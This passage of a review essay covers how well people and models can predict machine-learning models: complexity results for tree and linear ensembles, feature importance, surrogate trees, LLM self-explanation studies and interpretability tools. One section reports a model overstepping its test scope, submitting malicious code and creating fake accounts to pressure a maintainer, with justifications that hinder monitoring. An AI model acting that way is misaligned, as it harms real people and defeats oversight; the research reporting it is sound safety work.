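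The result for linear models is surprising because a single linear model is easy to interpret. Suppose two linear models have the same weights. One votes "yes" if the total is at least 1,000,000, and the other if it is at most 1,000,000. If a tie counts as "no", the ensemble outputs "yes" only when the total is exactly 1,000,000. To turn a "no" into a "yes", you have to find a set of features whose weights add up to exactly that number. With 40 features, there are about a trillion possible sets. Finding the right one is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, and Bassan and colleagues use it in their proof.

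| Question | Unlimited number of trees | A few trees | Linear models needed to make it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the output | hard | easy | 2 |
| Does this set fix the output? | hard | easy | 2 |
| How many combinations give the same output? | hard | easy | 1 |
| Smallest set that fixes the output | harder | hard, as for one tree | 5 for the "harder" level |

In the table, "harder" means Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete. As with counting, the subset-sum problem is difficult because of long numbers. If all the weights are small whole numbers, a computer can list every total they can reach. Linear ensembles can therefore be hard to analyse in general, but two short scoring systems used together may still be easy.

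Bassan and colleagues recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. This would also help a person follow a single prediction, which requires answering at most 100 questions with ten trees of depth 10 and up to 300 with 100 trees of depth 3. But it helps less if the person wants to read the whole model, because the deep trees can have 10,240 leaves in total and the shallow ones 800.

### What the results assume

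Each hardness result in these tables depends on an assumption listed below, and nobody has proved or disproved any of these assumptions.

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Finding the smallest change is harder for networks and forests than for one tree or one linear model | P ≠ NP |
| Counting combinations is harder for linear models, networks and forests than for one tree | P ≠ NP |
| Finding the smallest set that fixes the output is harder for networks and forests than for one tree | NP ≠ Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> |
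| Finding the smallest change is harder with 36 network layers than with six | The classes of the W(Maj) hierarchy are all different |
| For *k* trees, no method avoids a power of the trees' size that grows with *k* | FPT ≠ W[1] |

P is the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, so P ≠ NP means some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved in polynomial time. The last two assumptions come from parameterized complexity, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem depends on one feature of the input, such as the number of trees.

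Until recently, researchers often relied on a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *An Isomorphism between Subexponential and Parameterized Complexity Theory* defines it as the hypothesis that no method can solve 3-SAT with *n* variables in 2<sup>o(n)</sup> steps, which roughly means that the time must grow exponentially. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it, and Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, reports the result for a general audience. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, points out that refuting the hypothesis does not prove that P equals NP. Results that assume only P ≠ NP therefore still stand.

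Bassan and colleagues describe ensembles as exponentially less interpretable than their base models, but P ≠ NP implies only that the time grows faster than any fixed power of the input size. The hypothesis that would have justified "exponentially" for problems like 3-SAT is false. It also implied that FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one reason to believe that assumption but does not disprove it.

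The refutation makes no practical difference to someone analysing a forest today. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider (2026) calculated that the new method is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Whether a computer's difficulty tracks a person's

The formal approach is closer to counterfactual simulation, especially the original version in which a person has to find a change that gives a desired output. These results do not measure forward simulation, because a computer can run a linear model, a forest or a network on one input in polynomial time, and by that standard all of them are equally easy to predict. A computer takes a fraction of a second to produce the 6,000 answers that take a person more than eight hours.

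A problem that is easy for a computer may take a person far too long. Finding the smallest change to the input that alters a linear model's prediction is still formally easy with 10,000 features, because a computer can sort 10,000 numbers quickly, but a person would need many hours. The formal ranking puts all linear models in one class, so it doesn't reflect how the number of features makes a text classifier much harder to predict than a lender's three-feature model.

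Complexity classes describe the worst case as models grow without limit, so a problem that is hard for a computer may be easy for a person when the model is small. Finding the shortest explanation for a path is NP-complete, but anyone could find it in a tree with four leaves. Large real forests may also be easier to analyse than the worst case. Bassan and colleagues cite several tools that analyse tree ensembles by turning the question into a logic problem and passing it to a fast solver.

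The fact that a computer can solve a problem easily is weak evidence that a person can. Computational hardness is good evidence that people will fail on some large models, because a person with pencil and paper has no general method that a computer couldn't also carry out. If no computer can reliably find the smallest change in a large forest, an unaided person can't either.

Participants in the experiment by Slack and colleagues did best with trees and worst with networks, which loosely fits the ranking. But their task was to work out the effect of a given change, which a computer can do easily for all three models. The experiment also did not include forests, so it cannot show whether people find a few large trees easier than many small ones. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a test of whether a formal idea of interpretability agrees with common opinion about the human one. They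 do not claim to have found the right definition.

### Feature importance scores

People usually summarise an unreadable forest with a score for each feature. Breiman proposed one way to calculate the scores, using the examples left over from each tree's training, which are about a third of the total. The program shuffles one feature's values among a tree's leftover examples, runs them through that tree again, and records how much the forest's error rises. A large rise means the forest was relying on that feature.

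Sometimes the scores are very informative. Breiman grew a forest that predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from 16 of their votes. Shuffling one of the votes tripled the error, while shuffling any other vote had much less effect. A forest that used only that one vote was wrong 4.3% of the time, about as often as the forest that used all 16.

The scores are harder to interpret when features share information. On records of diabetes tests, the second feature had the highest score, followed by the eighth and the sixth. A forest trained on only the second feature was wrong 29.7% of the time. Adding the eighth reduced this to 29.4%, but adding the sixth instead reduced it to 26.4%. The eighth feature had a high score because the forest used it often, although it mostly repeated information in the second.

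Breiman found two interchangeable features in the records of 155 hepatitis patients. Each alone gave an error of 14.3%, and using both was no better. Logistic regression had picked out two different features, and its error with all the features was 17.4%, compared with 12.3% for the forest. He took this as evidence that a more accurate model gives better information about what matters. The argument is fair for hepatitis, but it does not make the forest's output for a particular patient easier to predict.

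The scores leave out too much for that purpose. A person who knows that savings matter most in a lender's forest does not know how much saving is enough, or what the forest predicts when savings are high but the applicant has missed a payment. Breiman partly addressed this for the hepatitis patients by plotting the two features against the forest's estimated probability of death. These plots show the direction of each feature's effect but not how several features combine in one patient.

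Breiman's score also compares the outputs with the truth, whereas a person trying to predict the model needs to know when the outputs change. Suppose shuffling a feature flips 10% of a forest's yes-or-no outputs, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. The error rate stays the same, so the score is zero, but someone who ignored the feature could mispredict 10% of the outputs.

Other scores divide a single output among the features. The best known use Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. Bassan and colleagues show that calculating these values exactly is tractable for a few trees but intractable for large voting ensembles, even if the features are independent. Exact scores would still be a summary, and people who saw the weights of a linear text classifier during training hardly improved at guessing its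 outputs.

### One tree in place of the forest

A surrogate tree addresses the problem more directly because it gives the person a model to simulate. A program runs the forest on many inputs and trains a small tree to reproduce the forest's outputs. The tree's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the forest.

If the fidelity is 90%, a person who follows the small tree perfectly predicts the forest 90% of the time, in a few seconds per case. If the person follows it correctly only 95% of the time and a slip always reverses the answer, the score is

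0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%.

This may be much better than anyone could do by reading a few of the forest's trees. But a person cannot tell from the surrogate which 10% of its answers are wrong. A bank that used it to explain refusals would give some applicants a reason unrelated to the forest's vote.

A surrogate's accuracy also limits how faithfully it can imitate the forest. On the letters dataset, a single tree was wrong 12.4% of the time and the forest 3.4%. The two disagree whenever only one is right, so they disagree on at least 9% of cases. A surrogate can disagree with the forest less often than that only if it is more accurate than that tree, which may require many more leaves. Merging the trees can in principle reproduce the forest exactly, but Bassan and colleagues note that no polynomial-time method can do this for every forest if P ≠ NP.

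A surrogate may also be as unstable as any other tree. Breiman found that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error, so two surrogates might approximate the same forest equally well but use different splits.

On the congressional votes, a tree with a single question would probably make the same prediction as the forest for more than nine in ten members and be about as accurate, so an analyst could use that tree instead. On the letters, the forest is more accurate than the simpler tree only because of cases where the two disagree, so a person relying on the tree would mispredict the forest in the cases that justify using it.

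## Large language models: predicting behaviour from explanations

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one word, or part of a word, at a time. A model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, uses nearly all of them to produce each piece of text. At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need more than 1,200 years to work out the first word of its answer. Since nobody can simulate such a model from its weights, researchers test whether an explanation helps somebody predict the model's next answer.

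The model usually writes the explanation itself, and this is called a self-explanation. It can be a chain of thought, which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer, or a post-hoc explanation, which is written afterwards. A self-explanation is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer, but nothing guarantees that it does. Faithfulness does not determine whether an explanation helps a person predict the model's behaviour, since an unfaithful one may still help and a faithful one may be too vague.

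### Guessing without the explanation, then with it

The usual test has five steps:

1. The experimenter gives the model a question and records its answer and explanation.
2. The experimenter changes the question and records the model's new answer, but keeps it hidden.
3. A predictor, who may be a person or another model, sees the original question, the original answer and the changed question, and guesses the new answer.
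4. The predictor sees the explanation as well and guesses again.
5. The experimenter checks both guesses against the model's actual answer.

Suppose a model answers that a 45-year-old patient does not have heart disease, and the changed question describes the same patient at 70. A predictor who knows only the first answer may guess "no" again. A predictor who also reads the explanation that the patient is young for heart disease may guess "yes" instead. The explanation helps if the model answers "yes" to the changed question, and misleads the predictor if the model answers "no".

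The gain is the simulation score with explanations, *S*<sub>1</sub>, minus the score without them, *S*<sub>0</sub>. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *S*<sub>0</sub>).

If the score rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 points and the normalised gain is 10/30, or 33%.

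The experimenter changes the question because an explanation often reveals the answer it explains. Anyone who reads "the patient is young, so heart disease is unlikely" can predict the answer "no" to the original question without learning anything else about the model. It also helps to show the predictor the original answer in both rounds, so that an explanation that only repeats it adds no information. However, if the two questions overlap, the explanation may also contain the answer to the changed one. One way to check for this is to test whether another model's explanation helps the predictor just as much.

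The two rounds come from Hase and Bansal's 2020 experiments with people. Chen and colleagues later applied counterfactual simulation to language models' self-explanations and had language models write the changed questions. Mayne and colleagues point out that this work scored only predictions made with explanations, so it could not measure how much the explanations added. They also object that some questions tested knowledge of the world. In one example, a model compares weights to explain its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the changed question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The predictor needs to know what the model has learned about dollar bills, which the explanation does not mention.

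### People became more confident but hardly more accurate

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both people and language models as predictors of model behaviour. The yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, required background facts. Language models wrote three sets of changed questions, and the researchers produced four more sets with specific kinds of edit, such as replacing a key word or changing "all" to "some".

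Twenty-eight volunteers were asked to predict the answers of a "robot" rather than give their own. The robot was in fact GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The table shows how often they were right, with 100 questions of each kind.

| How the question changed | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Rewritten by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
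| An assumption reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Background facts added | 76% | 82% |
| Key word replaced | 76% | 80% |
| "All", "most" or "some" changed | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain is about 15 correct guesses in 700, which could easily be chance. People's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that rise may have come from seeing the question a second time, since everyone first guessed without the explanation. But if the explanations caused most of it, they made people much surer of predictions that were hardly better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly warns that unfaithful explanations may give users unjustified confidence in a model's outputs.

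The volunteers' written reasons suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. They had more trouble when the new question changed a condition that the explanation did not mention. Sometimes a persuasive detail misled them. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant wrongly predicted that the model would call police work dangerous.

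Language models gained far more from the explanations. Hong and Roth tested a weaker and a stronger model as judges, using explanations from three models. The weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15. The stronger judge was already more accurate without explanations, so it had less to gain. The judges also had to decide whether they had enough information to infer the answer, and Hong and Roth recorded how often they guessed. Some of the gain may have come from guessing more often.

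On the questions that people answered, the judge's guess matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The judge's gain is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much people gain.

### The positive case for self-explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on seven datasets. Each question described a case, such as a patient, an employee or a driver's moral dilemma, and asked for one of two answers. For most datasets, the changed question was another real record that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoided implausible cases, such as a patient whose medical details contradict one another. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs of questions, and the predictors were five language models, with no human participants.

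Every model's self-explanations made its behaviour easier to predict. The average gain was 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and the normalised gain was 11% to 37%. For the best models, the explanations removed about a third of the prediction errors. Larger models gave more useful explanations within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

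The benefit varied more between datasets than between models. The normalised gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, whereas anyone relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue again.

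All five predictors were wrong after reading an explanation in 5–15% of cases. The rate was highest for the smallest models and about 6–9% for the leading ones. Therefore, even when explanations are useful on average, they are misleading in a substantial number of cases, and the predictor cannot tell which ones.

To find out whether a model has special knowledge of itself, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations were better for every family, but only slightly:

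| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The researchers take the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, but another model's explanation provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. The predictors apparently learned mostly a sensible reason for the answer, which any capable model could have supplied.

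### Written reasoning compared with highlighted text

The main alternative to a self-explanation is to highlight the parts of the input that influenced the answer. This method barely helped people guess the outputs of the hotel-review classifier. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two methods on 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage, and some questions could not be answered from it. GPT-5 mini predicted the answers of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights.

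Hong and Roth used a program to find the influential text by altering parts of the passage and measuring how the model's answer changed. They then put the result into a sentence, for example that the model relied mainly on a certain part of the passage.

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
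| Sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Single words hardly helped because they lacked context. Listing three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Rewording the evidence more fluently removed most of the benefit, so an explanation that reads better is not necessarily more useful for prediction.

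Answer leakage may account for some of the large gain from the chain of thought. One changed question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the judge predicted that the model would give a date. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That reasoning settles the new question directly, so it would have been just as helpful to someone trying to answer the question themselves.

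Hong and Roth tested for this by having the judge predict one model's behaviour from another model's reasoning. Llama's reasoning raised the score by 24.0 points when the judge was predicting Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was predicting the other two models. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the task, and the rest may be specific to Llama.

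### Predictors that can do without the explanation

Most of these results depend on language models standing in for people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026) suggests that these models bypass the explanation by solving the task themselves. In its experiments, they had to predict the behaviour of text classifiers that sorted film reviews, news stories or short biographies into classes.

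Like Hase and Bansal, the researchers balanced the test between texts that the classifier got right and texts that it got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true class would score 50%. But predictors that saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets. To do so they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, since

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%.

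They had seen none of the classifier's outputs, so they must have been making many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Balancing the inputs does not remove the advantage of sharing its mistakes.

Adding explanations changed few of the predictions. The researchers tried word highlights, written reasons and lists of concepts the classifier had learned. The gains were small with three of the four language models they used as predictors. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method associated the class "dentist" with teeth and dentistry, while another treated professors and scholarship as evidence against it. The average score was 71.2% with either method. Explicitly telling the predictor to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

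Hiding the class names, so that the predictor has to choose between "Class 0" and "Class 1", stops it from solving the task until it works out which class is which. But an explanation can then leak answers by revealing the names. The researchers created an explanation that did only this, for example by linking Class 0 with "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real method. They recommend including such an explanation in every test with hidden names, and using more of the classifier's errors as test cases.

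The researchers add that their results don't prove that the predictors ignored the explanations. The gains were clearest for classes that were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictor's own knowledge was less useful.

Mayne and colleagues subtract the score obtained without explanations, so they do not count this shortcut as a benefit of the explanation. But this does not show whether a person would benefit, since someone who knows less about the task may need the explanation more or be less able to use it.

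### Why the studies disagree

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from ordinary self-explanations. They had one model look for unexpected behaviour in another model's replies, mostly to prompts from real conversations, and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 explained code containing a function called "randomNum(max, min)" and misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 replies. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", it did so in only one of 30, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

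Five language models of varying strength had to judge whether a particular edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. They did this with and without self-explanations from two Qwen models, and the explanations helped none of them.

| What the model was doing | Predictor | Gain from self-explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Answering yes-or-no questions of general knowledge | 28 people | 2 points |
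| Answering yes-or-no questions of general knowledge | Two language models | About 15 and 31 points |
| Classifying patients, employees and other cases | Five language models | 4 to 11 points |
| Answering questions about a passage | One language model | 3 to 4 points post hoc, 18 to 24 with reasoning |
| Behaving unexpectedly in conversations | Five language models | None |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because of the task, and this probably explains most of the difference. Both teams tested Qwen models, and Karvonen and colleagues found that explanations helped neither weak nor strong predictors. A medical record contains a short list of facts, and an explanation that names the important ones can be applied to a similar record. In a long conversation, the cause may be a detail that the explanation doesn't mention. Karvonen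 and colleagues also selected surprising behaviour, so their result does not show that self-explanations are useless for ordinary answers.

Whether the predictor is a person or a language model seems to matter more in Hong and Roth's first study, where explanations helped people much less than they helped language models. The comparison is inexact, because people saw only GPT-4's explanations and a subset of the questions. Chains of thought were no better than post-hoc explanations in that study but far better in the second. The task may explain this difference, because in the second study the reasoning about a passage could also contain the answer to the next question.

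Madsen, Chandar and Reddy found in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) that the faithfulness of a model's self-explanations depended heavily on both the model and the dataset. They concluded that people cannot generally trust these explanations.

The evidence on self-knowledge also conflicts. Karvonen and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on the same data to predict how edits would change Qwen's behaviour, then did the same for Llama's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Mayne and colleagues did no such training and found a small advantage for self-prediction. An advantage that small may appear in some tasks and not in others, or disappear once another model has enough examples to learn from.

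Part of the shortfall in every study arises because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is therefore not conclusive evidence about an explanation. If a model answers "yes" 80% of the time, even a perfect predictor will be right only 80% of the time. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would reach a normalised gain of 77.8% for one Qwen model. The actual figure was 35.6%, so the variation in answers did not explain most of the gap. Karvonen and colleagues dealt with the problem by running each prompt 30 times and asking how often the behaviour occurred.

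### What a model answers about an attack and what it does

An investigation of a security incident shows that predictions based on a model's own statements can fail badly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that models took unauthorised actions against real people during its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. The tests allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

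In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations for the institute. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Someone who relied on that answer to predict its behaviour would often have been wrong to expect no attack.

Asking a model whether an action is harmful is different from asking it to explain itself or to say what it will do, so a model can call an action harmful and carry it out without strictly contradicting any prediction. The reasoning the model wrote during the task might have been a better guide to its behaviour, because in it the model often treated the targets as part of a simulation. But the model gave invalid justifications for this, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make models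 harder to monitor. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

### Looking at internal mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. This comes closer to inspection than reading a model's self-explanations does, because the researchers study the network itself. Many of their tools measure activations, the numbers that the network's units produce while it processes a text.

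Interpretability research can explain one part of a language model without making the whole model predictable. For example, researchers found that when a model writes a rhyming couplet, its activations at the end of the first line already represent a possible last word for the second. Someone who reads that word from the activations can predict the rhyme, but not the rest of the line or the model's answer to a medical question. This kind of understanding is closer to what Lipton calls decomposability than to simulatability.

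Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such partial accounts improve prediction. Several of them had helped develop the tools, which makes their negative result more convincing. They gave a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation with Gemma 3 and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. It could also consult one of three tools:

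- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activations at a chosen word in ordinary prose.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, each with a short label.

The test contained 1,294 claims that an edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was at most 15. The researchers scored the predictions by AUC, also used in the pneumonia studies, which here measures how well the predictions ranked true claims above false ones.

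| What the predictor could see | AUC |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Conversation and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, no matter how many times the predictor could consult them. They also didn't help when GPT-5.5 was the predictor, or with a second target model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, its score falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

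The predictors did use the tools' output. In one conversation, Gemma filled in the name of a streaming channel, "xqc", which the user had not mentioned, by copying a default value from elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions at that point were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. In other cases the descriptions helped the predictor avoid a mistake, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

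The descriptions usually included both the prompt detail and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. Among 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of the cause in only three. Knowing which concepts are active in a network is therefore not enough to predict what it will do when the input changes.

The same kinds of tool have helped in other experiments, where researchers trained a model to have a secret habit or goal and an investigator had to discover it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this training leaves unusual concepts in the activations, which stand out because they appear nowhere in the prompt. When an ordinary detail of the prompt causes a behaviour, no concept stands out in this way.

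The test covered only tools that read activations, and tools that trace how the weights connect one feature to another might do better. It also did not let the predictor alter activations and observe the result, a common method in mechanistic research, because that would come close to running the experiment whose outcome it had to predict. Anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see what happens, so the tools matter most when no such check is available, for instance when Anthropic uses them to look for signs that a model recognised a test without saying so. The tools failed on questions with known answers, which is a reason to be cautious about what they suggest in those cases.

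## Whether being able to predict a model is enough to understand it

Researchers can find out which concepts are active inside a language model and still fail to predict what it will do. People can also predict a model's behaviour while knowing little about how it works. Arora and colleagues note that researchers treat simulatability as a proxy for understanding a model, but the two can differ.

### The case for prediction

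People are poor judges of which explanations help them. Hase and Bansal tested five ways of explaining a model, and only two clearly helped people predict its behaviour: LIME on tabular data, and a prototype-based method in the counterfactual test. Participants' ratings did not predict which explanations would help. A prediction test does not rely on such ratings because it counts right and wrong answers.

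The test can also be applied without a theory of understanding. Philosophers disagree about what understanding and causation are, but a researcher can still check whether a person correctly predicted that a lender's model would refuse a loan.

Many people also need to be able to predict a model's output. Räz points out that builders, users, policymakers and the people whom a model is used to judge all have an interest in its outputs, and that nobody can challenge a decision without knowing what it is. A loan applicant mainly wants to know whether the loan will be approved and what would change that decision.

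Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, apply the same standard to research on a model's internal mechanisms. They argue that claims about mechanisms must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, because otherwise they merely describe the model. They also point out that two models may behave identically even though one reasons soundly and the other relies on a fragile shortcut. A defender of the predictive definition can answer that a fragile shortcut fails on some input, so somebody who could predict both models on every possible input would know where their behaviour differs.

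### Predicting without knowing how the model works

People who have never inspected a model may still predict it because they have watched its behaviour, like the person who watched a spam filter for a year, or because they know the task. In one test in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, language models had to predict how a classifier would label film reviews. They gave the true label nearly every time, whatever explanation they had seen, so they were probably judging the reviews themselves. Subtracting the agreement baseline removes the credit for task knowledge but does not show what the remaining success depends on.

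Barbiero and colleagues examine this problem in their 2026 paper on symmetries, which are properties that stay the same under certain changes. They call predictability inference equivariance. Let *f* be the model and *g* the person's way of predicting it. If *s* translates inputs into terms the person understands, and *t* does the same for outputs, the condition is

*g*(*s*(*x*)) = *t*(*f*(*x*)) for every input *x*.

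Their example is a model with two features, which a person might know as "is a one" and "is black". When both features are 0, the model outputs 1, which translates to "yes". As with the odd and even digits in the first section, a person who works out the answer from the translated input must also get "yes". The table below adds invented outputs for the other three inputs, and the answers of two people who follow different rules.

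| Is a one | Is black | Model's output | Rule: "yes, unless it is a black one" | Rule: "yes, unless it is black" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | no | no |

The first rule matches the model on every row, so a person who uses it meets the condition, but the second fails on one row. Someone else could memorise the four outputs and predict them as well as the person using the first rule, without knowing how the model produces them.

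Memorising works only for tiny models, because each extra yes-or-no feature doubles the number of rows. For the ten-by-ten pictures in the first section, going through all 10<sup>30</sup> or so at a billion checks a second would take about 40 trillion years. (Barbiero and colleagues write that this number exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. The usual estimate is around 10<sup>80</sup>, which a picture of 17 by 17 pixels would pass.)

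A person who knows how a model works can predict its outputs without testing it first. Suppose a hallway light depends on whether the number of switches turned on is odd or even. Anyone who knows this rule could predict the light for all of the roughly 10<sup>30</sup> settings of 100 switches without trying any of them. Someone who has only guessed correctly on a sample has weaker grounds for expecting to be right next time. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that prediction is essential but not enough, because a person may match a model's outputs without understanding its internal behaviour.

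They therefore add three conditions. The model should discard details that don't matter to the task, so that a person can check a short table of concepts instead of a vast table of pixels. Its concepts should have the meaning the person gives them. Translating "black" as "un" instead of "noir", for example, would change the meaning. The model should also have a form the person can reason with.

To illustrate this last condition, they imagine a student who can think only in weighted sums. The model outputs 1 when exactly one of its two features is 1, like the hallway light with two switches. No weighted sum can reproduce this, because if either switch alone raises the total above the threshold, both together raise it further, even though the light should then be off. A researcher who can also subtract 2 when both switches are up gets totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0, which match the light in all four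 cases. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

These conditions support prediction more than they replace it. They make predictions practical to check, keep the translation sound and let the person work out the output. Barbiero and colleagues propose the four symmetries as a hypothesis and accept that later research may add others.

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, starts from three premises about a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. The user and the model must agree on what each concept means, the concepts must determine the output, and the user must be able to follow how the concepts combine. For example, if a model labels a picture "apple" because the object is small and round, changing the background must not change the label. The paper lists simulating the model as only one use,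 along with controlling it and finding its faults. Researchers can choose different premises for a different user, much as mathematicians get different geometries by changing Euclid's postulates.

A person can predict a model's behaviour from habit, so the predictive definition must count only predictions that come from inspecting the model. A person also needs some understanding of the model's structure to predict confidently how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried.

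### Knowing the cause of a decision

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, a definition he takes from Biran and Cotton. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) gives both this definition and the predictive one, and cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that explanation requires a causal model and not just associations. For example, a person may notice that a lender's model refuses most applicants from one district, and predict refusals from the address. But the model may not use addresses, and may be refusing these applicants because of missed payments.

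Miller emphasises an account of causation in which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. People seem to reason this way. He describes an experiment in which Gerstenberg and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they judged collisions between balls. The participants looked along the path that a ball would have taken without the collision.

Counterfactual simulation applies the same reasoning to a model. Anyone who can work out the totals for applicants A and B in the first section knows that the lender approved A but refused B because of B's second missed payment. Miller adds that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, so the right answer depends on the comparison. If someone compares B with an applicant who has three months of savings instead of two, the reason is the missing month.

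A person can predict a model's output in ordinary cases without knowing which features determine it. Miller imagines a program that identifies spiders, insects and similar animals in pictures. Spiders have eight legs, eight eyes and no wings, whereas beetles have six legs, two eyes and two wings. Anyone with this list can predict the label of a normal spider or beetle. The program's explanation for labelling an animal a spider and not a beetle is that it has eight legs. But the list does not show how the program would label an animal with six legs, eight eyes and no wings. If it still output "spider", the number of legs alone did not determine the label.

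Changing one thing at a time can also miss a cause. If two of a fire alarm's detectors sense smoke, clearing the smoke from only one leaves the alarm on. As Miller summarises it, Halpern and Pearl's formal account of causation allows a cause to consist of several events, as long as none is irrelevant. Here the cause is both detections together, and a person finds it only by changing both.

Some causes of a model's behaviour lie outside the model. Miller's imaginary user asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. It learned this because almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider", which nobody could find out by simulating the finished program. Similarly, a reader could predict exactly how asthma would change a pneumonia patient's score without knowing that asthma patients in the training data had received intensive care.

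Miller's definition therefore requires more than the predictive one. To know the causes inside a model, a person must be able to predict the effects of changes, including changes to several features at once. To know the causes outside it, they also need information about the training data and the world. However, his definition cannot easily replace the predictive one, because it does not include a test. The obvious way to find out whether someone understands a cause is to ask what would have happened without it, and their answer is a prediction. Asking whether they feel satisfied would be less reliable, because Miller reports that people rarely expect an explanation to give more than one or two of an event's many causes.

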